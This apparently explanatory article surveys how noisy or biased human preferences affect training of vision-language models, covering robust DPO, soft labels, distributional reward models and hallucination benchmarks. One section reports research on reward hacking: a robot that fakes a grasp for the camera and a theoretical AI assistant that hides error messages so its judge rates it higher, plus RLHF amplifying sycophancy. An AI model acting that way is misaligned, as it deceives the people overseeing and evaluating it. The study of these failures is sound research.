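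### Which datasets keep the votes

Most of these datasets don't let anyone check how divided the judges were. Each example in VL-RewardBench and both versions of Multimodal RewardBench consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A pair that split the annotators two to one looks the same as a unanimous pair, so a developer can't turn the votes into soft labels or estimate which annotators were more reliable. VLFeedback provides GPT-4V's scores and explanations, but these come from a single automatic judge.

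SHEEP is the exception. Mickus and colleagues publish each annotator's marks under an anonymous code, except for the test portion, which includes the human-written responses. They keep the test labels private so that models can't learn the answers. They also give the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text, so every character has a soft label. In the French response about the sheep, the words "mouton noir" have a value of 1 because all three annotators marked them. The first word, "Le", has a value of one third because only one annotator marked it, as part of marking the whole response.

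## What a model can learn from inconsistent or mistaken preferences

If a preference dataset records only one choice for each pair of responses, nobody can pick out the mistaken choices afterwards, but one can still calculate how different kinds of mistake affect a model trained on them. Random slips mostly increase the number of choices needed for training. When many judges share a mistake, the model can learn something false, and collecting more choices doesn't help.

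### Random slips

Suppose 90% of people prefer caption A to caption B, but everyone presses the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever caption they prefer. If $p$ is the true share who prefer A and $e$ is the rate of slips, the recorded share is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

which gives 74% here. Subtracting one half from each side shows what has happened to A's lead:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

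The lead shrinks, but A stays ahead as long as $e$ is below 0.5.

A smaller lead takes more choices to detect. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, the share observed in $n$ choices typically misses $q$ by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. To keep that error small compared with the lead, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(q-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$. Slips therefore multiply the number of choices needed by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

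This factor is about 2.8 for a slip rate of 20% and 25 for a rate of 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a corrected version of DPO, using upper bounds on the error of a simplified class of models.

The factor by which errors in preferences increase the data needed can be estimated roughly from agreement between judges. If each pair has one right answer and judges miss it independently at rate $e$, two judges agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Correcting this for chance gives $(1-2e)^2$, and the factor is 1 divided by this chance-corrected agreement. That is roughly twice as much data for the people who checked VLFeedback's preferences (about 0.52), and four times as much for the text comparisons in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (0.25). More data can therefore make up for moderate agreement if the errors are independent, but the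 agreement figure alone can't establish that they are.

Slips also shrink the differences between rewards. A 20% slip rate lowers a 90% preference for A to 74%, which reduces the Bradley-Terry reward gap between A and B from $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, to 1.0. However bad B is, the recorded preference for A can't exceed 80%, so the gap can't exceed 1.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for slips by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random (equivalent to a 5% slip rate), on the grounds that people keep making some errors however clear the choice is.

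### Mistakes that judges share

Voting works well against independent errors. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if an object is so hard to see that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and the majority of 51 is right about 7% of the time.

Most sets of images mix easy and hard cases. In the last column below, judges are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the images and 40% of the time on the rest, so their average is still 70%.

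| Number of judges | Majority right, all images equally hard | Majority right, easy and hard images mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 51 | over 99% | 77% |

In the mixed set, accuracy peaks at around 11 judges and then falls towards 75%, because a large crowd gets nearly every hard image wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if shared circumstances sometimes make judges less accurate than chance, the error rate of majority voting stays above zero however many judges vote. It also proves that voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly, when shared circumstances only add noise.

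*Odds Law* also gives an effective number of votes. If the correlation between judges is $\gamma$, then $n$ of them count as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\gamma$. The correlation in the mixed example is about 0.14, so any number of judges is worth at most seven. This describes how steady the vote shares are, though, and it is too optimistic about accuracy. Seven independent judges would be right 87% of the time, which the judges in the mixed example never achieve.

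Even when five judges all agree, they are wrong about 7% of the time in the mixed example, nearly always on the hard images, compared with about 1.4% for independent judges. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, therefore allows for two explanations as votes come in: the label may be correct, or the judges may share a bias.

AI judges can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The shared wrong answers are better evidence of shared mistakes than the majority's lower score, because a group can do worse than its best member even when errors are independent.

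Dawid and Skene's method weights judges by reliability to reduce the influence of unreliable ones. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), it had the lowest error when up to 40% of annotators were adversarial, but hard items raised the error of every method tested.

### When an invented detail wins

Judges can also care about truth and still reward a false statement. Take the earlier pair of captions, in which B is A plus an invented red umbrella. Someone who doesn't notice the mistake likes the extra detail and sees B as better by 1 on the reward scale, so they choose it 73% of the time. Someone who notices subtracts 4 and chooses B 5% of the time. If a share $s$ of judges notice, the share who choose B is

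$$(1-s)\,\sigma(1) + s\,\sigma(1-4)$$

| Judges who notice the mistake | Judges who choose B | Reward of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | +0.38 |
| 34% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 39% | −0.45 |
| 80% | 18% | −1.49 |

B wins if fewer than about a third of judges notice the umbrella, even though the penalty for a false detail is four times the value of the detail. This threshold rises toward one half as the detail becomes more attractive. Nobody seems to know how often raters notice such mistakes, but people miss rare targets in other tasks often enough that a win for B is a serious possibility.

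Training can then turn a slight preference among judges into a strong tendency in the model. The ideal solution to the RLHF problem multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose 60% of judges choose B over A, which gives B a reward advantage of 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of B against A then rise by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the starting model added the umbrella in 5% of its captions, the trained model adds it in 75%. A starting share of 0.1% rises to about 5%. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and other differences between captions also matter, but the preference still pushes the model in the same direction.

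Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They study language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their first results apply to any behavior. Training makes a behavior more common exactly when the starting model's responses with that behavior have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than those without it, where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means gentler training. If training is gentle, a higher average reward is enough. With stronger training, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh a difference in average reward.

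Training can reinforce a behavior that is only correlated with high reward. If judges like detailed captions and detailed captions tend to contain more mistakes, training can increase the mistakes even if nobody likes them. The same can happen if the developer skips the training and uses the reward model to pick the best of several captions. If each caption has a 5% chance of mentioning the umbrella, and the reward model prefers captions that mention it but otherwise scores them equally, the best of 16 will mention it 56% of the time.

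People's preferences contain biases of this kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing text data in which people tended to prefer responses that matched a user's views. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, learned rewards often favored agreement, and the models' behavior shifted accordingly. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop it from increasing. This is harder to do for images, because a developer can detect agreement by comparing the response with the user's message, but detecting an invented umbrella requires someone to look at the picture properly, which the judges failed to do.

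### Correcting for a known rate of slips

If the developer knows how often people slip, the training formula can make up for it. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the choice as recorded, and $L'$ the loss if the choice were reversed. An earlier method, conservative DPO, mixes the two:

$$(1-e)\,L + e\,L'$$

The robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the second term and rescales:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

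To see why subtraction works, call the loss for the person's true choice $L_t$ and the loss for its opposite $L_f$. The record is right with probability $1-e$ and reversed with probability $e$, so the top of the fraction averages

$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_t - eL_f\big] + e\big[(1-e)L_f - eL_t\big] = (1-2e)\,L_t$$

Dividing by $1-2e$ leaves the loss that clean data would have given.

In the example where slips turn a 90% preference into 74%, ordinary DPO would learn 74%. Conservative DPO would learn 64%, because it further weakens a preference that the slips have already weakened. Robust DPO would recover the 90%.

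Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, and the researchers reversed 40% of the preferences at random. After training on the noisy data, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean data also reached 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the conservative version did better than the uncorrected one (0.87 compared with 0.78), and the robust version reached 0.94.

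These tests suited the method because the slips were random and the researchers knew their rate. In practice, the researchers suggest choosing the rate by testing different values on held-out data. Guessing too high is risky: with an assumed rate of 30%, the corrected preference in the example would be 110%, and training would keep widening the gap between the captions until some other limit stopped it.

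The correction also assumes that every pair has the same error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the rate depend on the prompt and responses. This is more realistic for images, where a half-hidden object causes more errors than a large one in the foreground. But if the error rate for an item exceeds 50%, the recorded choices look like honest choices in favor of the wrong answer, and the method needs other information to tell them apart.

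Robust DPO's correction for accidental slips makes a shared mistake worse. If 60% of judges choose the caption that mentions an umbrella that isn't in the image, and the developer assumes a slip rate of 20%, the model learns a 67% preference for that caption. This happens because the correction treats some of the judges who noticed the mistake as having chosen the other caption by accident.

### Using the split in the votes

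With several votes for each pair, a developer can train on the split itself, as with soft labels for classification. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) does this with a small change to DPO. If a share $\hat{p}$ of judges prefer response 1, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,(2\hat{p}-1)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right]\right)$$

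The factor $2\hat{p}-1$ is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 60/40 split and 0 for a tie, so the model learns little from pairs that divide people. Conservative DPO can also use vote shares, but it trains the model to reproduce the split. For a 60/40 vote, it stops strengthening the model's implied preference once that reaches 60%. The new method keeps strengthening the preference for the majority's choice, but does so more weakly when the vote is closer.

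In the paper's main tests, the method usually beat both alternatives. On everyday planning tasks, Google's PaLM 2-L rated the trained model's answers above GPT-4's 72% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary DPO and 36% for conservative DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, all three scored below 5%. PaLM 2-L, rather than people, also supplied the vote shares, so the gains show that the trained models' answers got higher ratings from PaLM 2-L, but not whether they were more accurate.

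In the umbrella example, if 60% of judges preferred the false caption and 40% preferred the other, training would still push the model towards the false caption, but less strongly than if every judge had missed the umbrella.

### Differences the dataset doesn't record

When judges split 60/40, the split often has a cause, such as 60% of them having overlooked something. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a cause hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be who the judge is, what instructions they followed, or what they noticed.

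They prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. This can produce a winner that most people don't want. Take the liquid on a garage floor that one of Multimodal RewardBench's experts wondered about, which could be water or oil. Suppose 100 judges rank three answers, "can't tell", "oil" and "water":

| Judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
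|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | can't tell | oil | water |
| 44 | oil | water | can't tell |
| 5 | water | oil | can't tell |

A majority prefers "can't tell", the correct answer, to each of the other answers, but only 51% of the time in each case, for an average of 51%. "Oil" is preferred to "can't tell" 49% of the time and to "water" 95% of the time, for an average of 72%. The reward model therefore ranks "oil" first. If nobody had proposed "water", it would have ranked "can't tell" first.

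A recorded choice also doesn't show how much a person cares. If 60 people slightly prefer a livelier caption and 40 strongly object to its false detail, the livelier caption gets more votes even though the true one may be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. The reward model does rank responses in the right order when the hidden influences are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random slips fit that condition reasonably well, but false details don't, because they affect only some responses and only some judges notice them.

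Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can learn this from ordinary comparisons, without knowing who made them. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects people's choices.

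They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish the two. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. With another version of their model, scoring each response by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

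A cautious score like this might also help with image descriptions, if the model learned that judges disagree about a certain kind of claim, such as the make of a distant car. But it could also penalize a true statement that many people fail to verify. And if all the judges miss the same kind of mistake, the range is narrow and the caution has no effect.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, use several reward estimates and give some weight to the worst case, arguing that scoring responses too low does less harm in the long run than scoring them too high. This helps when the estimates differ because there is little data. In a toy example with 8 prompts and 8 responses, a reward model trained on a perfect annotator's choices still made mistakes, and their method corrected them. But if the judges favor a mistaken description, estimates learned from their choices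 will all favor it too.

### Judges who see only part of the situation

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people compare short videos of its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where the camera angle made it look like a successful grip. The judges may all have agreed, since the video looked the same to everyone. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

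*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory in which a judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses whichever option seems better on average under that belief. RLHF then rewards the model for how good its behavior looks to the judge.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation has a value of −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. A judge who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure gives it −0.6, much better than the −5 for a visible error message. Hiding the error scores worse than showing it only if the judge is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

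Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF leads to behavior that looks best to the judge but isn't, then compared with the best behavior, either the judge overestimates the results more, the model gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating them, or both. In the second case, the model is like a student who spends the whole hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

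*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to judges who can see everything but draw the wrong conclusion. This matters for captions because the people who judge them usually have the whole image in front of them. In the paper's model, feedback depends on the features a person believes are present, which may differ from the real ones. For example, someone might reward the umbrella caption because they mistakenly think there is an umbrella in the picture.

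One proposal is to treat feedback as a response to what the judge believed. If a person approved of the robot because they thought it had grasped the ball, the system should learn that grasping the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is. Similarly, a vote for the umbrella caption would count in favor of mentioning umbrellas that are really there. Finding out what people believed is difficult. For captions, one could ask them which statements they think are true, though this would take more work.

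Knowing what judges believe isn't always enough to work out their values from their choices. Lang and colleagues show that two different sets of values can lead to identical choices if they have the same average under every belief the judge might form. If judges never distinguish real umbrellas from invented ones, we can't learn from their choices how much they would mind an invented one. In four small simulations, a method that knew the judge's beliefs found the best behavior in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none.

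It may be easier to improve what the judge sees. *RLHS* (2025) suggests collecting feedback after people have experienced the outcome, when they are less uncertain about it. For an image, judges might be shown an enlarged view of each object that a caption mentions.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

Researchers disagree about whether a minority vote is a mistake or a real preference. If 74 of 100 choices are for A and 26 are for B, they could come from people who prefer A 90% of the time but choose the wrong option by mistake 20% of the time. They could equally come from 74 people who prefer A and 26 who prefer B, with no mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for mistakes, which in the second case would wrongly erase a real difference of opinion.

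Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue for keeping differences between annotators' preferences. They accept that misread instructions and wrong clicks are errors, but they consider differences in how people weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone worth preserving for their own sake, whether or not they improve a model. They cite a study of two text preference datasets in which over 30% of examples had some disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They want datasets to include every annotator's answer, though they acknowledge that telling errors from real differences remains hard in practice.

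This argument is convincing for matters of taste. A person who prefers short captions is the best authority on that preference, even when outvoted. But whether the picture contains an umbrella is a matter of fact. The 60 people who didn't notice that the umbrella was absent don't hold a point of view that a model ought to represent, and a person who notices is right even if nobody else does.

Every vote on a factual question is still worth keeping, because a split is a sign that the item needs checking. The object may be hard to see, the category may be unclear, or a few people may have looked more carefully than the rest.

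A choice between two captions reflects both taste and beliefs about what the image shows. One person may choose the umbrella caption because they didn't notice the mistake, and another because they noticed it and thought it harmless. Xu and colleagues want to keep differences in values like the second, but the recorded choice is the same in both cases. A developer could separate the two by first asking whether each statement is true, and then asking for preferences only among captions judged accurate. Disagreement in the second step would be about length, style and emphasis. All the judges could still miss the umbrella mistake in the first step, so the developer would also need some images whose contents are known from another source.

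## Whether training on visual preferences has made models more accurate

Preference training should make a model more truthful if judges notice false statements and object to them more than they like the detail those statements add. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training vision-language models on judgments about images and counting hallucinations before and after. The counts usually fall, but sometimes only because the model describes less. Some large drops also came from training that used no preferences.

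### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained the first vision-language model to use RLHF. They sampled pairs of answers from one model for 10,000 image conversations and paid crowd workers $3,000 to compare them. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered which was more helpful only if they saw a tie. An answer that mentions an umbrella that isn't in the image should therefore lose whenever a worker notices the error.

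To measure hallucination, the researchers wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that had made an earlier model, LLaVA, hallucinate. GPT-4 isn't given the image, and scores each answer from 0 to 6 for truth and informativeness by comparing it with a human-written reference answer. LLaVA-Bench, in the other column below, measures the general quality of answers.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
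|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| With added human-written answers and captions | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, then RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, then RLHF with factual information | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers much better in general but no more truthful. Sun and colleagues found that the model had raised its reward by writing longer answers. The reward model contributed to the problem because it began as a copy of a similar vision-language model. It often failed to detect the hallucinations it was supposed to penalize, however carefully the workers had chosen between answers.

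The researchers then gave the reward model human-written captions or explanations for each image. They also subtracted points for length and for wrong answers to questions with known answers. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1, but the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Most of the total gain had come earlier, when ordinary training on human-labeled data raised the score from 1.3 to 1.8.

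The improvement was partial, as one example shows. The models were asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, though nobody was riding it. The earlier models answered "woman" and "man". The final model answered that the picture shows only a parked motorcycle, but then discussed what gender the rider might be.

### Correcting the false words

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) changed the annotators' task. They argue that people can't easily rank two long answers with different faults, and that even a clear choice doesn't show what the right answer would have been. Training on a ranking also teaches the model about every difference between the two answers, whether it matters to people, merely tends to accompany good answers (as certain words do), or is random variation in phrasing.

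Annotators rewrote the false parts of a model's responses and left the rest unchanged. They corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Each corrected response was then used as the preferred version, with the original as the rejected one.

When an annotator ranks two descriptions and doesn't notice that one mentions an umbrella that isn't in the image, that description can still win, and training can then reinforce the mistake. A missed umbrella matters less when the annotator corrects a description instead, because it stays in both the original and the corrected version and training has little effect on it.

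The loss is DPO with extra weight on the corrected words. In place of the ordinary log-probability of a response, it uses

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i|x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_i|x, y_{<i})\right]$$

where $y_i$ is a token, $y_{<i}$ the text before it, $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus 5 times the number of corrected ones. If 10 out of 60 tokens are corrections, they get half of the total weight instead of a sixth.

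To test the result, human annotators marked hallucinations in answers to 146 questions. The starting model was Muffin. VQAv2 is an older dataset of short human answers to questions about images.

| Training | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
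| VQAv2 and corrections, weighted loss | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's headline figure is a 34.8% reduction in invented objects. The share of answers with any hallucination fell by 26%, and half of that drop came from VQAv2. But the corrections account for the whole drop in invented objects, which is good evidence that they taught the model something. The weighted loss itself made a difference of only two percentage points, or about three answers.

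On LLaVA-Bench, the model's score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and its score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6, while its score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1.

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 of the human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as training on those 2,200 comparisons. But the comparisons were of another model's answers, so they may have covered mistakes that Muffin rarely makes. Corrections are probably more efficient than rankings, but the difference between the two tasks may not fully explain the factor of ten.

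### A much larger set of human rankings

The dataset in *RLHF-V* is tiny by later standards. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists human-annotated sets of up to 120,000 comparisons. For the largest, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators spent two months scoring responses for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, then ranking them overall. Questions that needed long answers took them over eight minutes each on average. When all the responses were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added deliberate mistakes to one.

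After training on these rankings, LLaVA-OneVision 7B won 37% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, up from 15%. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%, or 37 of 96 questions. Its average score on the same questions rose from 3.22 to 4.08, so the answers became more informative but were false just as often. On Object HalBench, which counts captions that mention objects missing from COCO's labels, the rate fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, a difference of seven captions out of 300.

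Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction in hallucination as notable, but it is small compared with the improvement in conversation. This may be because the overall ranking combined accuracy with everything else annotators liked.

Their reward model writes a critique of each response before scoring it. A version without critiques ranked all the responses to a question correctly about half the time. When the researchers supplied the annotators' own comments as the critique, the figure rose to about 90%. The model was evidently better at weighing faults that someone had pointed out than at finding them itself.

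### Fewer false statements or fewer statements?

A model can avoid hallucinations by mentioning only what is obvious. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. A hallucination rate is therefore more informative when reported with coverage, the share of objects in a picture that the caption mentions. The AMBER benchmark measures both.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, report AMBER results for models trained on 180,000 machine-made pairs of responses. No person compared the responses. Software produced the rejected ones by weakening the image given to a model or by having a language model insert errors. Qiu and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO learns too much from easy pairs, in which the rejected response is obviously wrong. Their method uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP scores how well each response matches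 the image, and LLaVA gives the probability of each response. The method then raises $\beta$ for easier pairs, up to twice the usual value.

Zhang and colleagues also raise $\beta$ for pairs with a wide gap, but in order to give those pairs more influence. Both descriptions are right at different stages of training. If $h$ is how far training has already moved the model towards the preferred response, DPO pushes it further with a strength of

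$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

At the start, $h$ is 0 and the push has strength $\beta/2$, so a higher $\beta$ makes it stronger. As $h$ grows, the push weakens, and it weakens sooner with a higher $\beta$.

These are the AMBER results for two of the three models:

| Model and training | Mentioned objects that are false | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
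| with DPO | 5.5% | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| with DA-DPO | 4.3% | 28.0% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 8.4% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
| with DPO | 7.7% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| with DA-DPO | 7.0% | 51.8% | 64.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 mentioned more of what was in the pictures and made fewer mistakes, so its improvement didn't come from mentioning less. The improvement in LLaVA-OneVision, a newer and wordier model, largely did. If each object it mentions is equally likely to be false, its original figures imply about 14 objects per caption ($1 - 0.916^{14} \approx 0.71$) and its final figures about 10. If it had kept mentioning 14 objects at the new error rate of 7.0%, about 64% of its captions would still contain a hallucination. By this rough estimate, two thirds of the drop from 70% to 52% came from mentioning fewer objects.

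The training also lowered some other scores. With ordinary DPO, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, fell from 62% to 45%. DA-DPO limited the loss to about two points. LLaVA-OneVision's score on LLaVA-Bench fell from 80.0 to 73.7 even with DA-DPO.

### Learning to look or learning the phrasing

A model may also learn to recognize a rejected response from its wording. If rejected captions often end by mentioning a person in the background, the model can lower its loss by mentioning such people less often, without relying more on the image.

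A test in *RLHF-V* suggests that something like this can happen. Yu and colleagues measured how often models mentioned common objects that weren't there, first across all pictures and then in a scene where those objects are typical, such as a person in a street. The rate was higher in the typical scene by an average of 1.7 percentage points for their model and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that their model relies less on what a scene usually contains. But their model also made far fewer of these errors overall (3.9% compared with 21.8%), so the typical scene increased both models' rates by a similar proportion, a little over 40%. This is only a hint, because the two models had different starting points, but it is consistent with a model that has become more cautious about mentioning objects while still expecting the same ones in a given scene.

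One remedy is to make the model compare images as well as texts. Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, took 10,000 existing pairs from a dataset called Silkie. The preferences came from GPT-4V, according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023). For each pair, software finds an important object in the picture and covers more and more of it, making a list of up to five versions. The model then learns to give the preferred answer a higher probability the more of the object is visible. With $S_k$ for how much training has raised the answer's log-probability on image $k$ (times $\beta$), and the images in order from clearest to most covered, the added loss is

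$$-\log \prod_{k=1}^{5} \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{5} e^{S_j}}$$

If training raises the answer's probability by the same factor for all five images, the loss stays at $\log(5!)$, or about 4.8. The model can reduce the loss only by responding to what is visible in the images.

On Object HalBench, 49.7% of LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions contained a hallucination before training, 42.3% after ordinary DPO and 24.3% after LPOI. DPO and LPOI used the same preferences, so the extra improvement didn't require better judges. The benefit was smaller on AMBER, where the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 31.9% to 26.4%. Coverage on AMBER rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.9%, so the improvement wasn't simply due to captions mentioning less.

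Pesaran zadeh and colleagues also had three crowd workers compare answers to 80 questions and choose the more accurate and reliable one. The workers preferred LPOI's answers to those of two other methods. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.82, but the study doesn't report how often their choices were right.

### DreamRealm

Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, edit pictures so that a model's wrong answers become correct. Suppose a picture shows a small red block and the model tends to answer "large". An image generator enlarges the block and changes as little else as possible. The model then trains on both pictures, with "small" as the correct answer for the original and "large" for the edited version.

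Another model checks each edit first. Twelve professional annotators then judge whether the edited image supports its answer, at 500 an hour, or about seven seconds each, and discard any they are unsure about. In a second round, reviewers look at all the versions of a picture together and remove any pair whose answer also fits another version. The final dataset has 43,483 edited pictures, about 30% of the candidates that entered the editing stage.

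In the first round, one person decides, without a vote. Like ImageNet's original procedure, this round encourages people to accept plausible answers. The second round addresses that weakness by showing the alternatives. But Cui and colleagues don't report agreement between annotators, and their experiments vary the edits and the loss but not the human review, so we can't tell how much the reviewers contributed. Because unclear cases are discarded, the edited pictures also give the model no practice in answering "can't tell".

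If $s_{ij}$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $j$ given image $i$, the loss for each matching pair includes two comparisons:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}$$

The first term tests whether the model can tell which answer fits the image, and the second tests whether it can tell which image fits the answer. With $n$ versions of a picture, a model that ignores the image can't get the average of either term below $\log n$, so clues in the wording aren't enough.

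The results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, depend heavily on which test is used. HallusionBench consists of questions about images, many of them charts and illusions. MMVP has 150 pairs of similar images that need different answers, and a model must answer correctly for both images in a pair.

| Training | Captions with a hallucination (Object HalBench) | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP pairs correct |
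|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| Original pictures only, ordinary fine-tuning | 11.0% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| Random edits | 8.0% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Edits based on the model's mistakes, DPO | 11.3% | 69.1% | 74.0% |
| Edits based on the model's mistakes, full method | 8.7% | 80.0% | 74.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the unedited pictures, without preference data, cut the number of captions with hallucinations by almost two thirds. It also made the model worse at answering questions about images. The model may have learned to write shorter captions, which this benchmark wouldn't detect because it doesn't measure how much of an image a caption describes. A model can therefore hallucinate much less in its captions without perceiving images any better.

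The last row is much better evidence. A model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both halves of an MMVP pair, so the rise from 63% to 75% must reflect better use of the pictures. The other two models that Cui and colleagues trained gained only 3.3 percentage points each, or five pairs. One of them, InternVL3.5-8B, also invented objects in 15.3% of its captions, up from 12.0% before training.

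The contrast is even sharper for RLAIF-V, an older model in the same study that learned from other models' feedback. It hallucinated in 8.3% of captions, slightly fewer than the best Qwen model, but got 24.7% of MMVP pairs right, about the rate expected from guessing.

### Human or machine feedback

Zhang and colleagues argue that human annotation is necessary because models miss subtle differences between responses. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o matched their annotators' rankings less well than human experts did. But those rankings defined the right answers, so this result can't show that people judge images more accurately.

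Qiu and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with ordinary DPO, once on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback that GPT-4V had judged and once on 10,000 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF that people had judged. The table gives hallucination rates.

| Source of the preferences | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.4% | 54.7% | 57% |
| GPT-4V | 34.5% | 49.0% | 65% |
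| People | 33.7% | 58.3% | 57% |

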